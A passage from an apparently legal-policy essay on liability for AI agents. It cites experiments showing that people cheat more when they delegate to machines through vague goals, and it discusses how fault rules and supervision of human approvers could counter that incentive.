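Users have the opposite incentive. If their liability falls as the agent decides more, they benefit from setting a goal and not asking how the agent will reach it. In the hacking experiment, Brown's blame fell from 87 to 50 when he left the method to the AI. A user willing to profit from a crime would therefore have good reason to give vague instructions.

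Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that many people use vague instructions this way. In one experiment, 597 participants either reported ten die rolls themselves or had a machine report them. They earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
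|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By giving the machine an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The results were similar in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because people never have to tell the machine to lie. Participants faced no legal liability, so a rule that also reduced the damages they owed could only add to the temptation to cheat.

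The effect may be smaller for office agents, which usually take written instructions. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter said they had asked for cheating, which is close to the result for explicit rules. The stakes were also just a few cents. But a manager who tells an agent to "get these bills paid by Friday, whatever it takes" is acting much like a participant who turned the dial toward profit.

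Other people may also be more lenient toward someone who delegates to a machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants could delegate a task to another person or to an algorithm that performed equally well. The results suggest that delegating to the algorithm can make it easier to escape punishment. This seems to conflict with the bank-team studies, in which working with an AI increased a person's responsibility. One possible explanation is that the person in the bank team was still doing the work rather than delegating it.

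If users bore all the liability, they would gain nothing by giving vague instructions, but developers would have little reason to make their agents safer. Ordinary fault rules handle both problems better, because a firm is at fault for failing to supervise its agent. Kolt's criterion, the ability to prevent harm, has a similar effect. Under either rule, a court could ask how often the approver had caught the test invoices that the firm slipped into the queue. If the approver had almost never caught them, the approval button would count against the companies that relied on it.
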